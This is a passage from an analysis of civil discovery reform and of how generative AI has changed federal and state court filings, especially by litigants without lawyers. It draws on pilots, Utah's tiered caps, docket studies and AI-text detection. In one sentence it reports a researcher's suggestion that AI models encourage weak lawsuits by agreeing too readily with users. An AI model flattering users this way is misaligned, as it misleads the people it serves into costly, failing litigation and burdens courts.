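The pilot included pro se litigants, but its combined results may not show how well the system worked for them, because they can hide large differences between represented and unrepresented parties. A lawyer will know which documents are relevant and which are privileged, while a pro se litigant may hand over too much, too little or nothing. AI could help a pro se litigant write a proper response, but it could also produce a plausible one that leaves out important documents. To find out how fully pro se litigants complied, researchers would need to compare what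 those litigants disclosed with the records they had.

### Miami-Dade's case management teams

The circuit civil court in Miami-Dade County, a Florida state court, tested a different approach, which relied more on court staff. In 2016 it began one of the first pilots funded by the State Justice Institute to test thirteen recommendations from a national committee on civil justice. One recommendation was that courts assign cases to simpler or more intensive procedures according to what each case needs. The Civil Justice Initiative evaluation focused on another, that courts create civil case management teams.

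Under the team model, trained staff take over routine work so that the judge can concentrate on decisions that need a judge. Staff can check whether the plaintiff has served the defendant, notice missed deadlines and send a simple case toward a quick resolution. They can also move a case to more intensive management if it turns out to be complicated. Being able to move cases later addresses the problem that made tracking fail in RAND's pilot districts, where it was hard to tell from the first papers how much attention a case would need. Utah's more mechanical system sets discovery limits mainly by the amount of money at stake.

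Miami-Dade's circuit court heard civil claims above $15,000 at the time, and most smaller claims went to county court, so the pilot left out many of the small disputes where AI-assisted drafting should have the greatest effect. Team management might suit those disputes because many follow a common pattern, but staff would need to handle far more cases.

### What happens when caseloads double

The pilots provide no reliable estimate of how many minutes each method takes a judge. RAND collected time sheets, but Kakalik and colleagues left them out of their analysis of discovery management because they could not separate time spent on discovery from time spent on other work. They also suspected that judges who declined to fill in the sheets managed cases differently. The design of each method still shows which parts of a judge's work would grow with the caseload.

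| Method | Judge's work | If the number of cases doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Standard discovery deadline | A line in a form order, then rulings on extensions | Setting deadlines stays cheap, but extension requests grow |
| Joint discovery plan | Reviewing a short report and making an order | Reports double, with the parties doing most of the work |
| Early conference | Preparation and a meeting in each case | Conference time doubles |
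| Early trial date | Scheduling, then holding the trials that remain | More trials compete for the same courtroom days |
| Automatic exchange of information | Resolving disputes about compliance | Disputes double if parties comply as often as before |
| Case management team | Decisions that staff cannot make | The court needs more staff, and difficult cases still reach the judge |

Early conferences are the most vulnerable to higher case volume. Suppose a judge receives 400 civil cases a year and spends half an hour preparing for and holding a conference in each. That takes 200 hours, or five 40-hour weeks. With 800 cases it takes ten weeks. A judge who cannot find the extra five weeks has to shorten the conferences, hold them in fewer cases or hold them later. Conferences held after the first six months fall outside what RAND counted as early management.

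Magistrate judges can take over some pretrial management from district judges. Kakalik and colleagues found that this did not significantly change time or cost, and that lawyers were more satisfied. But the number of magistrate judges is also limited.

Judges can set trial dates in many cases because few cases reach trial. In Cantone and Lee's two samples, only 1 or 2 percent ended in one. At 2 percent, a judge with 400 cases would hold eight trials a year, and a judge with 800 would hold sixteen. If the judge with 800 cases has time for only ten trials, some dates will have to move, and lawyers will learn that they can't rely on the others. Every scheduling order could still include an early trial date, but that date could do much less to speed up the case.

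Automatic exchange looks more durable because it relies mostly on the parties rather than the judge. At the rates in the Arizona and Illinois pilot, fewer than ten of every thousand participating cases would have a motion to compel in Arizona, and about thirty would in Illinois. Doubling the caseload would therefore add relatively few disputes for the judge, which is one attraction of proposals to extend automatic disclosure. But those rates come from a period when people had to spend time writing motions. If the number of disputes per case also doubled, the total would be four times as high. Parties can also send more requests after the exchange, so the volume of requests needs a separate limit.

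Sending more cases to mediation would not solve the problem either. The mediation programmes RAND studied cost courts $130 to $490 per case in 1995 dollars and did not significantly reduce time or litigation costs. They made cases more likely to end in a payment, which could make weak claims more attractive if defendants were paying mainly to avoid further expense.

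## Before-and-after studies of proportionality rules and numerical limits

Active case management takes more of judges' time as caseloads grow. Rules that limit discovery in advance could avoid this, but only if the parties follow them without a judge's help. Federal courts have relied mainly on a general proportionality standard. Utah combined that standard with low fixed caps, and its results are the best evidence on how caps work in practice.

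### Three decades of the federal standard

Complaints about disproportionate discovery are almost as old as the federal rules. Grimm quotes a field study, presented at a 1951 symposium, in which lawyers generally liked discovery but some said its expense and delay were "out of proportion to the value". The drafting committee first wrote proportionality into the rules in 1983, noting that district judges had been reluctant to limit discovery. It later revised the requirement and moved it within the rules several times. In the American Bar Association's 2009 survey, 89 percent of lawyers still said litigation costs were out of proportion to the value of small cases, and 40 percent said the same of large ones.

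In 2015 the committee tried again by moving the proportionality factors into Rule 26(b)(1), which defines what a party may obtain. It also deleted a phrase that lawyers had used to justify requests as "reasonably calculated" to lead to admissible evidence. Grimm doubted that restating the requirement would achieve much. He had read nearly 200 opinions from 1983 to 2014 and found that judges already had many ways to keep discovery proportional, such as dividing it into phases, ordering a party to search a sample of its files first, or capping spending according to the likely recovery.

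Grimm also surveyed 42 district judges and 68 magistrate judges to find out why these methods had not solved the problem. He concluded that many judges saw their job as resolving disputes rather than managing cases, and that they had too little training in managing discovery. For example, a former prosecutor could become a judge and immediately have to oversee hundreds of civil cases. Grimm proposed a training program that would cover warning signs such as a party without a lawyer or one side holding most of the information.

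Training would help judges who don't know what to do, but it wouldn't give busy judges more time. A judge with hundreds of cases may reasonably wait for the parties to complain. Judges have also neglected more specific duties. A 1995 securities statute requires them to make Rule 11 findings, but *Judicial Mistakes in Discovery* (Zambrano 2018) reports that Todd Henderson and William Hubbard found these on the record in less than 14 percent of cases.

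### What changed after 2015

Judges quickly adopted the new wording. Zambrano found that more than 93 percent of about 1,000 published discovery decisions from 2016 mentioned the new standard, while about 7 percent applied the old one. He then compared 157 decisions with the lawyers' briefs. Judges applied the right standard in 97 percent of cases where the brief did, and in about 88 percent where it didn't. Most judges therefore caught the mistake in the brief, but such mistakes may have made judges more likely to err.

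Courts that mention proportionality don't necessarily allow less discovery, and studies of outcomes disagree. Baicker-McKee (2017), in *Mountain or Molehill?*, found a "staggering" early change in how often parties and courts used proportionality to narrow or reject requests, but could not tell whether it would last. Klonoff (2018), in *Application of the New "Proportionality" Discovery Rule in Class Actions*, concluded that the amendment had made little difference, based on what he describes as an anecdotal analysis of about 135 published class action opinions up to April 2018. Both could be right if judges began citing proportionality for limits they would previously have imposed on other grounds.

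Published opinions also can't show whether lawyers began sending narrower requests, or whether judges rejected more of them informally.

The Bolch Judicial Institute's *National Survey of Counsel Concerning 2015 Discovery Amendments to the Federal Rules* (2019) covers more of this private activity. It went to members of several bar organizations, and 503 lawyers replied. The "all respondents" column below includes lawyers who represent both sides about equally.

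| Effect of the proportionality amendment | Plaintiffs' lawyers | Defendants' lawyers | All respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower costs | 10% | 36% | 27% |
| No change in costs | 48% | 55% | 52% |
| Higher costs | 42% | 9% | 21% |
| Unfair or very unfair | 54% | 4% | 22% |

Sixty-seven percent saw no change in the frequency of discovery motions. The other answers are hard to interpret because the choices included "enhanced" and "worsened", and an "enhanced" frequency could mean more motions or fewer unnecessary ones.

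Plaintiffs' and defendants' lawyers also disagreed about who had to justify a request. The committee said it had not meant to change who bore that burden, but 53 percent of plaintiffs' lawyers said courts always or usually made the requester show proportionality first, compared with 21 percent of defendants' lawyers. The amendment may therefore have moved some costs from defendants to plaintiffs without reducing the total.

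Actual spending is even less certain. In the Duke Law-Bolch Judicial Institute survey of closed cases, 45 of the 65 lawyers who gave a figure said discovery made up 15 percent or less of litigation costs. That is lower than the medians in the 2009 survey by Lee and Willging, but the sample is too small to attribute the difference to the amendment. In *10 Years After the Rule Changes on Proportionality* (2025), Clements, a lawyer at a firm that defends companies, complained that many courts still did not analyze all six proportionality factors thoroughly. His clients would benefit from stricter limits, but Grimm made a similar complaint. None of these sources measures how many requests parties sent or how much they spent per case before and after 2015.

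### Utah's discovery tiers

Most civil litigation takes place in state courts, which received an estimated 16.9 million civil cases in 2013, compared with about 259,000 in federal court, according to *Seeking Proportional Discovery* (2018). Utah had modeled its discovery rules on the federal rules, but its rules committee came to believe that this approach suited large, complex cases and made ordinary ones too expensive for many people. On November 1, 2011, the Utah Supreme Court replaced the state's rules with a system that limits discovery according to the amount the plaintiff claims.

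| Standard discovery | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount claimed | $50,000 or less | Between $50,000 and $300,000 | $300,000 or more |
| Interrogatories | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Document requests | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Requests for admission | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Hours of depositions of fact witnesses | 3 | 15 | 30 |
| Time for fact discovery | 120 days | 180 days | 210 days |

Cases that don't claim a sum of money, such as divorces, go into Tier 2. A party that wants more discovery than its tier allows must file either a motion or an agreement reached with the other side. Either way, it must certify that the extra discovery is proportional and that it has approved a discovery budget.

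The reform changed much more than the number of requests. Each side must automatically disclose the witnesses and documents it may use, and ordinarily cannot use evidence it disclosed late. The requester has to show that a request is relevant and proportional, and a judge can order the requester to pay some or all of the cost. A party can accept a report from the opponent's expert or question the expert at a deposition, but not both.

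The National Center for State Courts, a research and support organization, evaluated the reform in 2015. It compared all the affected civil cases filed in the first half of 2011 with those filed in the first half of 2012, and followed both groups until June 2014. The main analysis covered the 9,474 earlier cases and 7,555 later ones in which the defendant filed an answer, since discovery rarely happens without one. The Center also surveyed lawyers about individual cases and held group discussions with 15 judges.

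The table shows results before and after the reform. Its first column comes from the Center's counts of cases still open after 540 days (about 18 months).

| Type of case | Still open after 540 days | Had a discovery dispute | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1, debt collection | 12% → 5% | 2.2% → 5.6% | 18% → 19% |
| Tier 1, other | 30% → 16% | 6.2% → 1.7% | 30% → 43% |
| Tier 2, family | 24% → 16% | 6.6% → 6.2% | Under 1% in both |
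| Tier 2, other | 34% → 23% | 10.2% → 8.3% | 33% → 49% |
| Tier 3 | 60% → 36% | 18.3% → 10.9% | 38% → 56% |

Cases ended sooner in every group. Disputes clearly declined in Tier 1 cases other than debt collection, but the declines in Tier 2 could easily be due to chance, and the decline in Tier 3 was only marginally significant. The remaining disputes arose roughly four months earlier, giving judges a chance to deal with them before they delayed the case.

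In debt collection cases, disputes more than doubled despite Utah's caps. Members of the rules committee suggested that creditors' lawyers had begun routinely filing motions about unanswered requests for admission. These lawyers handle cases in bulk, and one was the lawyer of record in 307 debt cases that closed in a three-month period. The caps limited what a lawyer could ask for in each case, but not how many cases or motions the lawyer could file. This high-volume filing is probably the closest the evaluation comes to the conditions AI creates.

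### How much of the improvement came from the caps?

Some plaintiffs seem to have claimed more money to get more discovery. Tier 1's share of tort cases fell from 74 to 41 percent, and its share of property cases fell from 65 to 25 percent. The share of Tier 2 judgments below $50,000 rose from 31 to 48 percent, which suggests that many of these cases would previously have been in Tier 1.

This movement makes each tier's results look better than they should. Moving the largest Tier 1 cases into Tier 2 can leave both tiers with simpler cases on average, even if no case changes. Combining the tiers removes this problem. Across all cases other than debt and family cases, the Center's figures imply that the share with a discovery dispute fell from about 9 to 6 percent, and the share still open after 540 days fell from 36 to 23 percent. Relabeling therefore does not explain all of the improvement.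 However, the mix of cases also changed, with contested tort cases rising from 116 to 435.

The settlement figures need a larger downward adjustment. Settlements also rose in cases where the defendant never answered, by about 4 percentage points in Tier 1 cases other than debt, 8 in Tier 2 cases other than family cases, and 9 in Tier 3. The Center suggests that lawyers may have started negotiating earlier because they knew the new rules would apply, but the increase could also have a cause unrelated to discovery. Subtracting this increase leaves a rise of roughly 8 or 9 points in each tier, about half to two-thirds of the original effect.

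At about the same time, one Utah district replaced full discovery motions with a four-page statement, a response due within five days, and a telephone hearing. The rest of the state soon adopted the same procedure. Courts also reorganized their staff, introduced electronic filing, and were still dealing with the aftermath of the 2008 recession. A comparison of two years can't separate the effects of these changes from those of the caps, the automatic disclosures or the new burden on the requester.

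One result does suggest that the reform could work without much help from judges. Cases sped up by a similar amount whether or not the district actively managed its civil cases. Most judges in the group discussions did not know that the court's computer system could monitor compliance with the new rules.

The numerical limits worked better than the deadlines. For almost every limit on requests and depositions, lawyers reported that parties stayed within it in about 90 percent of cases or more. Among cases that went far enough to test the deadline, only 38 percent in Tier 1, 25 percent in Tier 2 and none in Tier 3 finished fact discovery on time. A party can easily count its opponent's requests and refuse any over the limit, but neither side has much reason to complain about a missed deadline when both are running late.

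Parties rarely requested exceptions, filing contested motions for extra discovery in 0.4 percent of cases and agreements in 0.9 percent. Judges refused the request in only four of the 64 resulting orders. Many parties probably didn't need more discovery, since lawyers reported no formal discovery in about a third of Tier 1 and Tier 2 cases. Judges also suspected that lawyers were agreeing to exceed the limits without telling the court. Such agreements would make the caps less effective at limiting total discovery, but the caps would still protect a party that refused to agree.

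The evaluation cannot show whether the reform saved money, because the Center collected cost estimates only after it took effect. In Tier 1, 16 percent of lawyers agreed that the restrictions had lowered discovery costs in their case, and 47 percent disagreed. But lawyers also tended to deny that cases had become faster, though court records show they had. Only 19 percent of the lawyers contacted replied, and some seem to have confused their case with another.

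The evaluation found little sign that the low caps made it harder for people to bring small claims. The reform had no detectable effect on the number of cases filed. In Tier 1 cases other than debt collection, the share with lawyers on both sides rose from 42 to 61 percent. Members of the rules committee thought lawyers had become more willing to take small cases because discovery was less likely to cost more than the claim was worth. Judges said large firms could no longer overwhelm small ones with discovery requests.

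### Standards and caps when requests are cheap

Under a proportionality standard, a judge decides any request the parties can't agree on, while under a numerical cap a judge gets involved only when a party wants an exception. Suppose the plaintiff in a $100,000 contract case uses AI to write 200 document requests. The hours below are invented and cover arguing about the requests, but not searching for documents.

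| Hours spent | Proportionality standard | Cap of ten, no exception sought | Cap of ten, exception sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requester | 8 | 1 | 4 |
| Responder | 32 | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| Judge | 6 | 0 | 1 |

The requester takes an hour to generate and check the requests, and the responder takes six minutes to answer or object to each. Under the standard, each side spends four hours in talks, which resolve all but 50 requests. The requester then spends three hours on a motion, and the responder spends eight hours opposing it. The judge needs six minutes for each disputed request and an hour for a hearing.

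Under the cap, the responder answers the first ten requests and spends half an hour on a letter refusing the rest. If the requester seeks an exception, the motion takes three hours, including getting the client to approve a budget. The responder spends four hours opposing it, and the judge takes an hour to rule on all the extra requests together.

If the plaintiff sends 400 requests instead, the responder has to spend another 20 hours on objections under the standard, but still has to answer only the same ten requests under the cap. AI could help the responder write objections faster, but hasty objections would leave more disputed requests for the judge to decide.

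Making the requester prove proportionality is a weaker protection by itself, because AI can write 200 explanations along with the requests, and the opponent and the judge would still have to read them. Utah's budget requirement may hold up better because a lawyer has to get the client's approval, although people who represent themselves don't need anyone else's approval.

The example doesn't show that a party limited to ten requests can make each one broader. A single demand for "all documents concerning the contract" may require more searching than 50 narrow requests, so courts would still need a proportionality standard for requests within the cap. A low cap can also hurt an employee whose evidence is all in the employer's files, so how courts handle exceptions matters a great deal.

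AI could also make the limits easier to get around. The Center found no sign that plaintiffs without lawyers had inflated their claims, and thought they were unlikely to know the rules well enough to try. Such plaintiffs could now learn from an AI model that claiming $300,000 instead of $50,000 raises the limit on document requests from five to twenty, though that is still far fewer than 200.

Exceptions to the cap are a bigger risk for the courts. Utah's judges dealt with 130 motions and agreements for extra discovery in the 7,555 cases the Center studied, and approved nearly all of those they ruled on. If AI led parties to file such requests in 10 percent of cases, there would be about 750. Judges would have to refuse more of them, or the cap would gradually lose its effect.

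## Docket data on filings since generative AI

Utah's judges received few requests for extra discovery in 2012, when a person had to write each one. Federal court records now cover three years in which AI could write such filings for almost nothing, so they can show how much litigants have increased their filing.

### More cases without lawyers

Shah and Levy analyzed about 4.6 million federal civil cases filed since late 2004, leaving out prisoners' cases and mass litigation. For almost two decades, about 11 percent of the cases had a pro se litigant. The share was still 11.4 percent in fiscal 2023, which ended in September 2023, but rose to 14.5 percent in 2024 and 16.8 percent in 2025. Pro se cases grew from an average of 23,210 a year before fiscal 2023 to 41,490 in 2025, while the number of represented cases stayed roughly level.

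Nearly all the growth came from people suing without a lawyer. Cases with a pro se plaintiff rose from an average of 19,705 a year in 2015–2022 to 39,167 in 2025. Cases in which only the defendant lacked a lawyer fell from 4,650 to 3,896.

Official figures agree closely. U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts–Civil Pro Se and Non-Pro Se Filings, by District* lists 41,788 pro se cases among 249,782 non-prisoner cases in the year to September 2025, or about 17%. Other published shares can look inconsistent with this because they cover different cases. For example, ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets* puts the pro se share of lawsuits and appeals at about a third, which evidently includes prisoners.

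| Cases counted | Period | Pro se share |
|---|---|---|
| Non-prisoner cases (Shah and Levy) | Year to September 2025 | 16.8% |
| The same, from a case-level database without mass litigation (Shah and Levy) | Year to September 2025 | 19.9% |
| Non-prisoner cases with a pro se plaintiff (Cohen-Sasson) | December 2022 to September 2025 | 16.9% |
| Non-prisoner cases with a pro se plaintiff (Cohen-Sasson) | July to September 2025 | 22.3% |
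| All civil cases, including prisoners' (U.S. Courts) | Year to September 2025 | 29.6% |

Cohen-Sasson estimates that the share of cases with a pro se plaintiff grew by less than a tenth of a percentage point a year before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and by about three points a year afterward. The increase was gradual, with no statistically significant jump at the release. People slowly learning that AI could help them sue would produce this pattern, but so could other causes.

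The increase was also uneven. Shah and Levy sorted 86 categories of case by how often people litigated them without lawyers before AI, and called the 48 with the highest rates "simple" and the other 38 "complex". The simple group includes civil rights, foreclosure and employment discrimination, and the complex group includes patents and product liability. The pro se share rose sharply in the simple group and barely moved in the complex one.

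These labels describe what litigants did before AI, which does not always indicate what they can do with it. In federal court in Vermont, pro se cases rose from about 45 a year to 1,121 in fiscal 2024. Nearly all the additional cases asked the court to order the federal immigration agency to decide a delayed application. Applicants had shared instructions online, and one guide described having Microsoft's Copilot draft the papers and paying a freelance lawyer $150 to check them. This is the clearest example of AI bringing new people into federal court, yet Shah and Levy class this type of case as complex.

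The Vermont cases don't look like abuse either. Each applicant had a real application and a specific complaint about the delay. Removing Vermont lowers the 2024 share by only half a percentage point, so the state accounts for little of the national increase. In all but six states, pro se filings in 2025 exceeded the highest annual count from before generative AI.

### More activity in each case

Shah and Levy also matched 46 million docket entries to these cases. The entries come from 54 of the 94 federal districts, which handle about 80 percent of non-prisoner pro se cases. They counted only entries from the first 180 days of each case, to make recent cases comparable with older ones.

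For pro se cases filed in the second quarter of 2025, the number of entries per court was 158 percent above the average before AI. The increase reflects both more cases and more activity per case.

| Docket entries in the first 180 days | Before AI | Second quarter of 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per pro se case | 16.9 | 23.3 | +38% |
| Per pro se case, simple categories | 16.4 | 24.3 | +48% |
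| Per pro se case, complex categories | 19.0 | 19.2 | +1% |
| Per represented case | 18.2 | 22.5 | +23% |
| Per court, simple pro se cases | 802 | 2,234 | +179% |
| Per court, complex pro se cases | 227 | 413 | +82% |

If entries per case rose 38 percent and total entries rose 158 percent, the number of pro se cases per court must have risen about 87 percent. New cases therefore contributed more to the total than the rise in entries per case. In the complex categories, new cases account for almost the whole increase. Immigration suits like Vermont's may account for some of that increase.

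The smaller rise in represented cases could add more to judges' total workload, because represented cases outnumber pro se ones by about five to one. Applying the per-case figures to national filing totals gives a rough estimate that early docket activity grew by about 45 percent across all non-prisoner cases, with represented cases supplying around two-thirds of the increase. This assumes that one quarter's figures from 54 districts hold for the whole country over a full year. If the estimate is even roughly right, controls aimed only at people without lawyers would miss much of the growth.

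Docket entries are an imperfect measure of work. They include responses, orders and scheduling notices as well as motions, so one additional motion can generate several entries. A one-line notice counts the same as a 40-page brief. AI may have made motions longer as well as more numerous, but a count of entries would not reflect the added length.

Under the deterrence model, motions per case should grow faster than the number of cases, because most motions carry no filing fee. Represented cases fit this prediction so far, if docket entries are a fair proxy for motions. In 2025, the number of represented cases was about 7 percent above its earlier average, while entries per case rose 23 percent. Pro se cases don't fit the prediction, because their number grew much faster than the activity in each case. Writing an adequate complaint may have been a bigger obstacle for many people than the $405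 fee.

Either way, pro se docket activity has grown far less than drafting costs have fallen. AI cut the cost of a paper 400-fold in the earlier example, while pro se docket activity per court has grown about 2.6-fold.

Pro se cases are not taking longer. The share that ended within 180 days was about the same after generative AI arrived as in 2015–2019. The model predicted longer waits for rulings, so this counts against it, at least for now. Judges may have had spare capacity, or may be spending less time on each filing.

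It may also be too early to tell. Shah and Levy found the same stability over a full year, but their data end in December 2025, so that test covers only cases filed by the end of 2024, before docket activity rose sharply. A backlog that mainly affects longer cases would not yet appear in either test.

### How much of the text comes from AI

To look for AI more directly, Shah and Levy ran 1,600 federal complaints through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text. They drew 200 at random from each year from 2019 to 2026. Pangram flagged one of the 800 complaints from 2019–2022. The share flagged rose from 1 percent in 2023 to 3.5 percent in 2024, 10.5 percent in 2025 and 18 percent in early 2026.

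The 18 percent figure is weak evidence of how many pro se litigants use AI, because the sample of 1,600 documents included complaints by lawyers as well as by people without them. The sample probably contained too few pro se complaints, since it came from a public archive that depends largely on lawyers, journalists and researchers to upload documents. Several accounts misread the figure. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* describes the 1,600 documents as filings by self-represented litigants, and eDiscovery Today's *A Spike in Pro Se Filings Is Not Leading to Success* (2026) presents the results as a share of pro se filings.

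The 18 percent figure is also imprecise. It represents 36 of 200 complaints, and the margin of error runs from about 13 to 24 percent. The increase since 2022 is much too large to be a sampling accident, but the exact level in 2026 is uncertain.

Cohen-Sasson studied pro se complaints specifically, using 12,842 of them from fiscal 2018 to 2025. They came from two categories in which pro se filing had grown quickly, civil rights and "other statutory" cases. Instead of a commercial detector, Cohen-Sasson combined three measures of writing style:

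- how much sentence length varies, since AI tends to write more uniform sentences
- how often the text uses words that AI models favor
- how varied the vocabulary is, which tends to be higher in AI text

A complaint is flagged if its combined score on these measures passes a threshold. Some people write this way without AI, so Cohen-Sasson subtracted the share of complaints that passed the same threshold before ChatGPT. The net increase was 13.9 percent of free-form complaints and 4.3 percent of complaints on standard court forms, which leave less room for AI prose. For free-form complaints, a looser threshold gave 15.4 percent and a stricter one gave 10.3 percent.

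The share of flagged complaints also closely followed estimates of weekly ChatGPT users. This is weak evidence, because any two quantities that rise steadily over twelve quarters will be closely correlated. Better evidence is that the share of free-form complaints scoring high on all three features rose from about 2 percent before ChatGPT to about 8 percent afterward. Someone who used AI for research and then rewrote the text would probably still escape detection.

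### Whether AI-drafted complaints do worse

Cohen-Sasson found that courts dismissed 61.1 percent of the flagged free-form complaints and 53.6 percent of the unflagged ones. Flagged cases were also more likely to end before the defendant answered, at 47.8 percent compared with 39 percent. Flagged complaints had these worse outcomes even though they looked more like a lawyer's work, with a median of 6.0 legal citations per thousand words compared with 4.4.

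There was no significant difference in how often plaintiffs won, but only 47 flagged cases had a clear winner.

Shah and Levy, by contrast, found that outcomes had hardly changed. Among pro se cases that ended within 180 days, judges dismissed about 60 percent before AI and 63 percent after. Settlements rose from roughly 20 to 23 percent, losses fell from 19 to 13 percent, and pro se wins stayed below 1 percent.

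Shah and Levy compared all pro se cases before and after AI, while Cohen-Sasson compared flagged and unflagged complaints from the same period in only two categories. Flagged complaints made up about 18 percent of the finished cases in Cohen-Sasson's comparison. If they were 7.5 percentage points more likely to end in dismissal, they would raise the overall dismissal rate by only about 1.3 points. A change that small could easily go unnoticed in Shah and Levy's data.

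Timing may also exaggerate the gap Cohen-Sasson found. AI use grew every year, so flagged complaints are probably newer on average than unflagged ones. Among new cases, only those that ended quickly have an outcome, and quick endings are often dismissals. Flagged complaints could therefore look worse even if they were just as strong. Shah and Levy avoid this problem by giving every case the same 180 days to finish. Cohen-Sasson acknowledges that many recent cases are still pending but does not use a fixed window. Comparing flagged and unflagged complaints from the same quarter, over the same number of days, would show whether the gap remains.

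If it is real, it could come from the cases rather than the drafting. People with weak claims may find it hardest to hire a lawyer and so rely most on AI. Cohen-Sasson also suggests that models encourage some weak claims by agreeing too readily with users. Models may also, Cohen-Sasson suggests, be better at producing citations than at setting out the facts a judge needs.

When filings double, a stable dismissal rate still means more work for courts. The number of pro se cases that judges dismissed within 180 days rose from about 1,200 per quarter to more than 2,500. Settlements rose from about 390 to more than 900. Some of these settlements probably compensated people who would never have reached court without AI, and others may have been payments to avoid the cost of a defense, but the docket data don't show which were which.

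Most of the flagged complaints came from newcomers. The main plaintiff's name had not appeared earlier in Cohen-Sasson's sample in 79 percent of flagged complaints, compared with 70 percent of unflagged complaints. A preliminary analysis by Shah and Levy similarly suggests that existing pro se litigants are filing more often, but that new litigants account for much more of the growth. Prefiling orders would therefore do little to slow the growth.

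### State courts and the problem of detection

State courts handle most civil cases, but there is much less evidence about them. Stanford researchers looked for signs of AI-assisted writing in complaints from four state courts. In Santa Clara County, they found such signs in almost none of the complaints from 2022 but in more than a third of those they examined from 2026, according to *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* (Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI, November 2026). KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) reports that the San Francisco figure was also above a third and that both figures exclude debt collection cases.

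The Stanford researchers found that detectors can be very unreliable on legal documents. Depending on its settings, one detector flagged from 10 to 98 percent of the same 2026 Santa Clara complaints. Lawyers use a narrow vocabulary and a lot of standard wording, which gives a detector less evidence to use, and its makers may not have trained it on legal writing.

To choose better settings, the researchers used filings that they knew involved AI because judges had found fabricated citations in them. There were nearly 1,000 of these, according to Focal News' *Stanford Study Finds AI Use in Bay Area Civil Lawsuits Surged* (2026). They then estimated how many new complaints were more like these filings than like complaints from before ChatGPT. This method probably underestimates AI use, because people who submit fabricated citations tend to use AI carelessly, and a complaint by someone who edited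 the draft thoroughly may look quite different.

Focal News reports that 72 percent of self-represented complaints in Santa Clara showed signs of AI in 2026, up from 19 percent in 2024. About a third of lawyers' complaints also did. If the share across all complaints was close to a third, lawyers must have filed most of the complaints, and probably most of those with signs of AI. But Santa Clara is in Silicon Valley, where people may have adopted AI unusually early, so these rates might not apply to other counties.

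These figures also don't measure the growth in state litigation. Law360's *More AI-Generated Filings Could Be Coming To State Courts* cites National Center for State Courts figures showing that civil filings rose from 11.3 million in 2022 to 12.5 million in 2023, mainly because of contract disputes. Diane Robinson, a researcher at the Center, said court administrators don't know whether AI caused the increase.

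The timing makes it doubtful that AI explains most of the increase. The pro se share in federal court had not yet risen in fiscal 2023, and Stanford HAI reports almost no AI-generated text in Santa Clara complaints from the year before. The 2023 state court total was also still well below the estimated 16.9 million cases received in 2013.

### Other explanations for the increase

Everyone gained access to the same AI models at about the same time, so researchers have no comparison group of courts or litigants without AI. Shah and Levy argue that the pattern of the rise in pro se cases is hard to explain unless AI played a part, but they do not claim to have proved that AI caused it.

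Georgetown Law objects that attributing the recent rise in pro se filings to AI neglects other causes, such as the economy. US household debt reached $18.8 trillion by the end of 2025, and people who fall behind on their debts often can't afford lawyers. Pro se filings also rose 42 percent between 2008 and 2012, long before AI could have been responsible. Financial hardship could also explain why the recent increase is concentrated in simple cases, since people who litigate over patents or securities tend to be wealthier.

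But creditors usually sue debtors, so rising debt should produce more pro se defendants, and their number has fallen in federal court. Cohen-Sasson also found that the share of pro se cases with a fee waiver dropped from 42.3 percent before ChatGPT to 35.9 percent afterward. If poverty were driving the increase, that share should probably have risen. The automatic screening of fee-waived cases therefore now covers a smaller share of pro se complaints.

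Georgetown Law's other main explanation is that the federal government has enforced fewer laws on people's behalf. By October 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which polices lenders, had dropped or scaled back 42 enforcement actions, and the Justice Department's civil rights division had frozen new litigation. People who once might have relied on these agencies may now be suing for themselves. This could account for part of the large increase in fiscal 2025, but not for the three-point rise in the pro se share in fiscal 2024, before the administration responsible took office.

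Neither explanation accounts well for the 23 percent rise in docket entries per represented case, which cheaper drafting would easily explain. AI is therefore probably an important cause of the overall increase, but the data don't show how much of it AI caused.

Georgetown Law also considers AI detectors too unreliable for this research. It notes that the accuracy study Shah and Levy cite did not test Pangram on legal text, that detectors more often wrongly flag writing by non-native English speakers, and that paraphrasing can hide AI text. The first two concerns are less serious here because Pangram flagged only one of the 800 pre-ChatGPT complaints in Shah and Levy's sample, which suggests that it rarely mistakes ordinary legal writing for AI.

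According to Stanford HAI, existing detectors, including Pangram, either failed to recognize AI in court filings or needed extensive tuning. Shah and Levy's 18 percent figure is therefore more likely too low than too high.

### Newer federal totals

Federal filings have grown quickly since these studies. National caseload figures from U.S. Courts show 458,756 filings of all kinds in the year to June 2026, up 18.8 percent from a year earlier. Civil filings per authorized judgeship rose from 425 to 530, while the number of judgeships has stayed at 677 since at least 2021. When filings are weighted by how much work each kind of case usually requires, the number per judgeship rose less, by 14 percent.

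Much of this growth may have little to do with AI. Law Street Media's *The Biggest Lawsuits of 2026* (2026) reports that petitions from people held in immigration detention increased almost eightfold during the second Trump administration. A new detention policy can increase the number of petitions whether or not AI is used to draft them. Shah and Levy include these petitions in their simple group, so immigration enforcement may also have contributed to their 2025 figures.

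Measured growth in filings also depends on the starting year. TRAC's *Civil Filings for March 2026* (2026) counts 36,656 new federal civil cases that month, 27.9 percent more than a year earlier but only 1.2 percent more than five years earlier. Mass litigation can distort such comparisons. Shah and Levy excluded one Florida district's total for fiscal 2020 because it contained about 196,000 pro se filings, several times the usual number for the whole country.

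eDiscovery Today gives a newer count of 29,323 pro se cases "so far in 2026", as of May, but the start date is unclear. If the count runs from the start of the fiscal year in October to the end of May, the annual rate would be about 44,000, slightly above the 2025 total. If it starts in January, the rate would be about 70,000. Until U.S. Courts publishes totals for fiscal 2026, the safest conclusion is that pro se filings have not fallen back.

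### The volume of discovery requests

None of these studies counts discovery requests, because parties exchange them privately and don't normally file them with the court. The docket should include motions about discovery, but Shah and Levy do not report these separately.

The 180-day window would miss many discovery disputes anyway. Serving the complaint, responding to it, holding the planning conference and answering the first requests can together take longer than that, so a discovery dispute may not reach the judge until the window has closed. The rise in docket entries is mostly evidence about the opening stage of a case, when parties argue over whether it should continue.

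Pro se complaints are also a poor guide to how much discovery has grown. Many of these cases end before discovery begins, and the most expensive discovery is between represented parties. A company's lawyers could be using AI to send five times as many document requests without any increase in docket entries.

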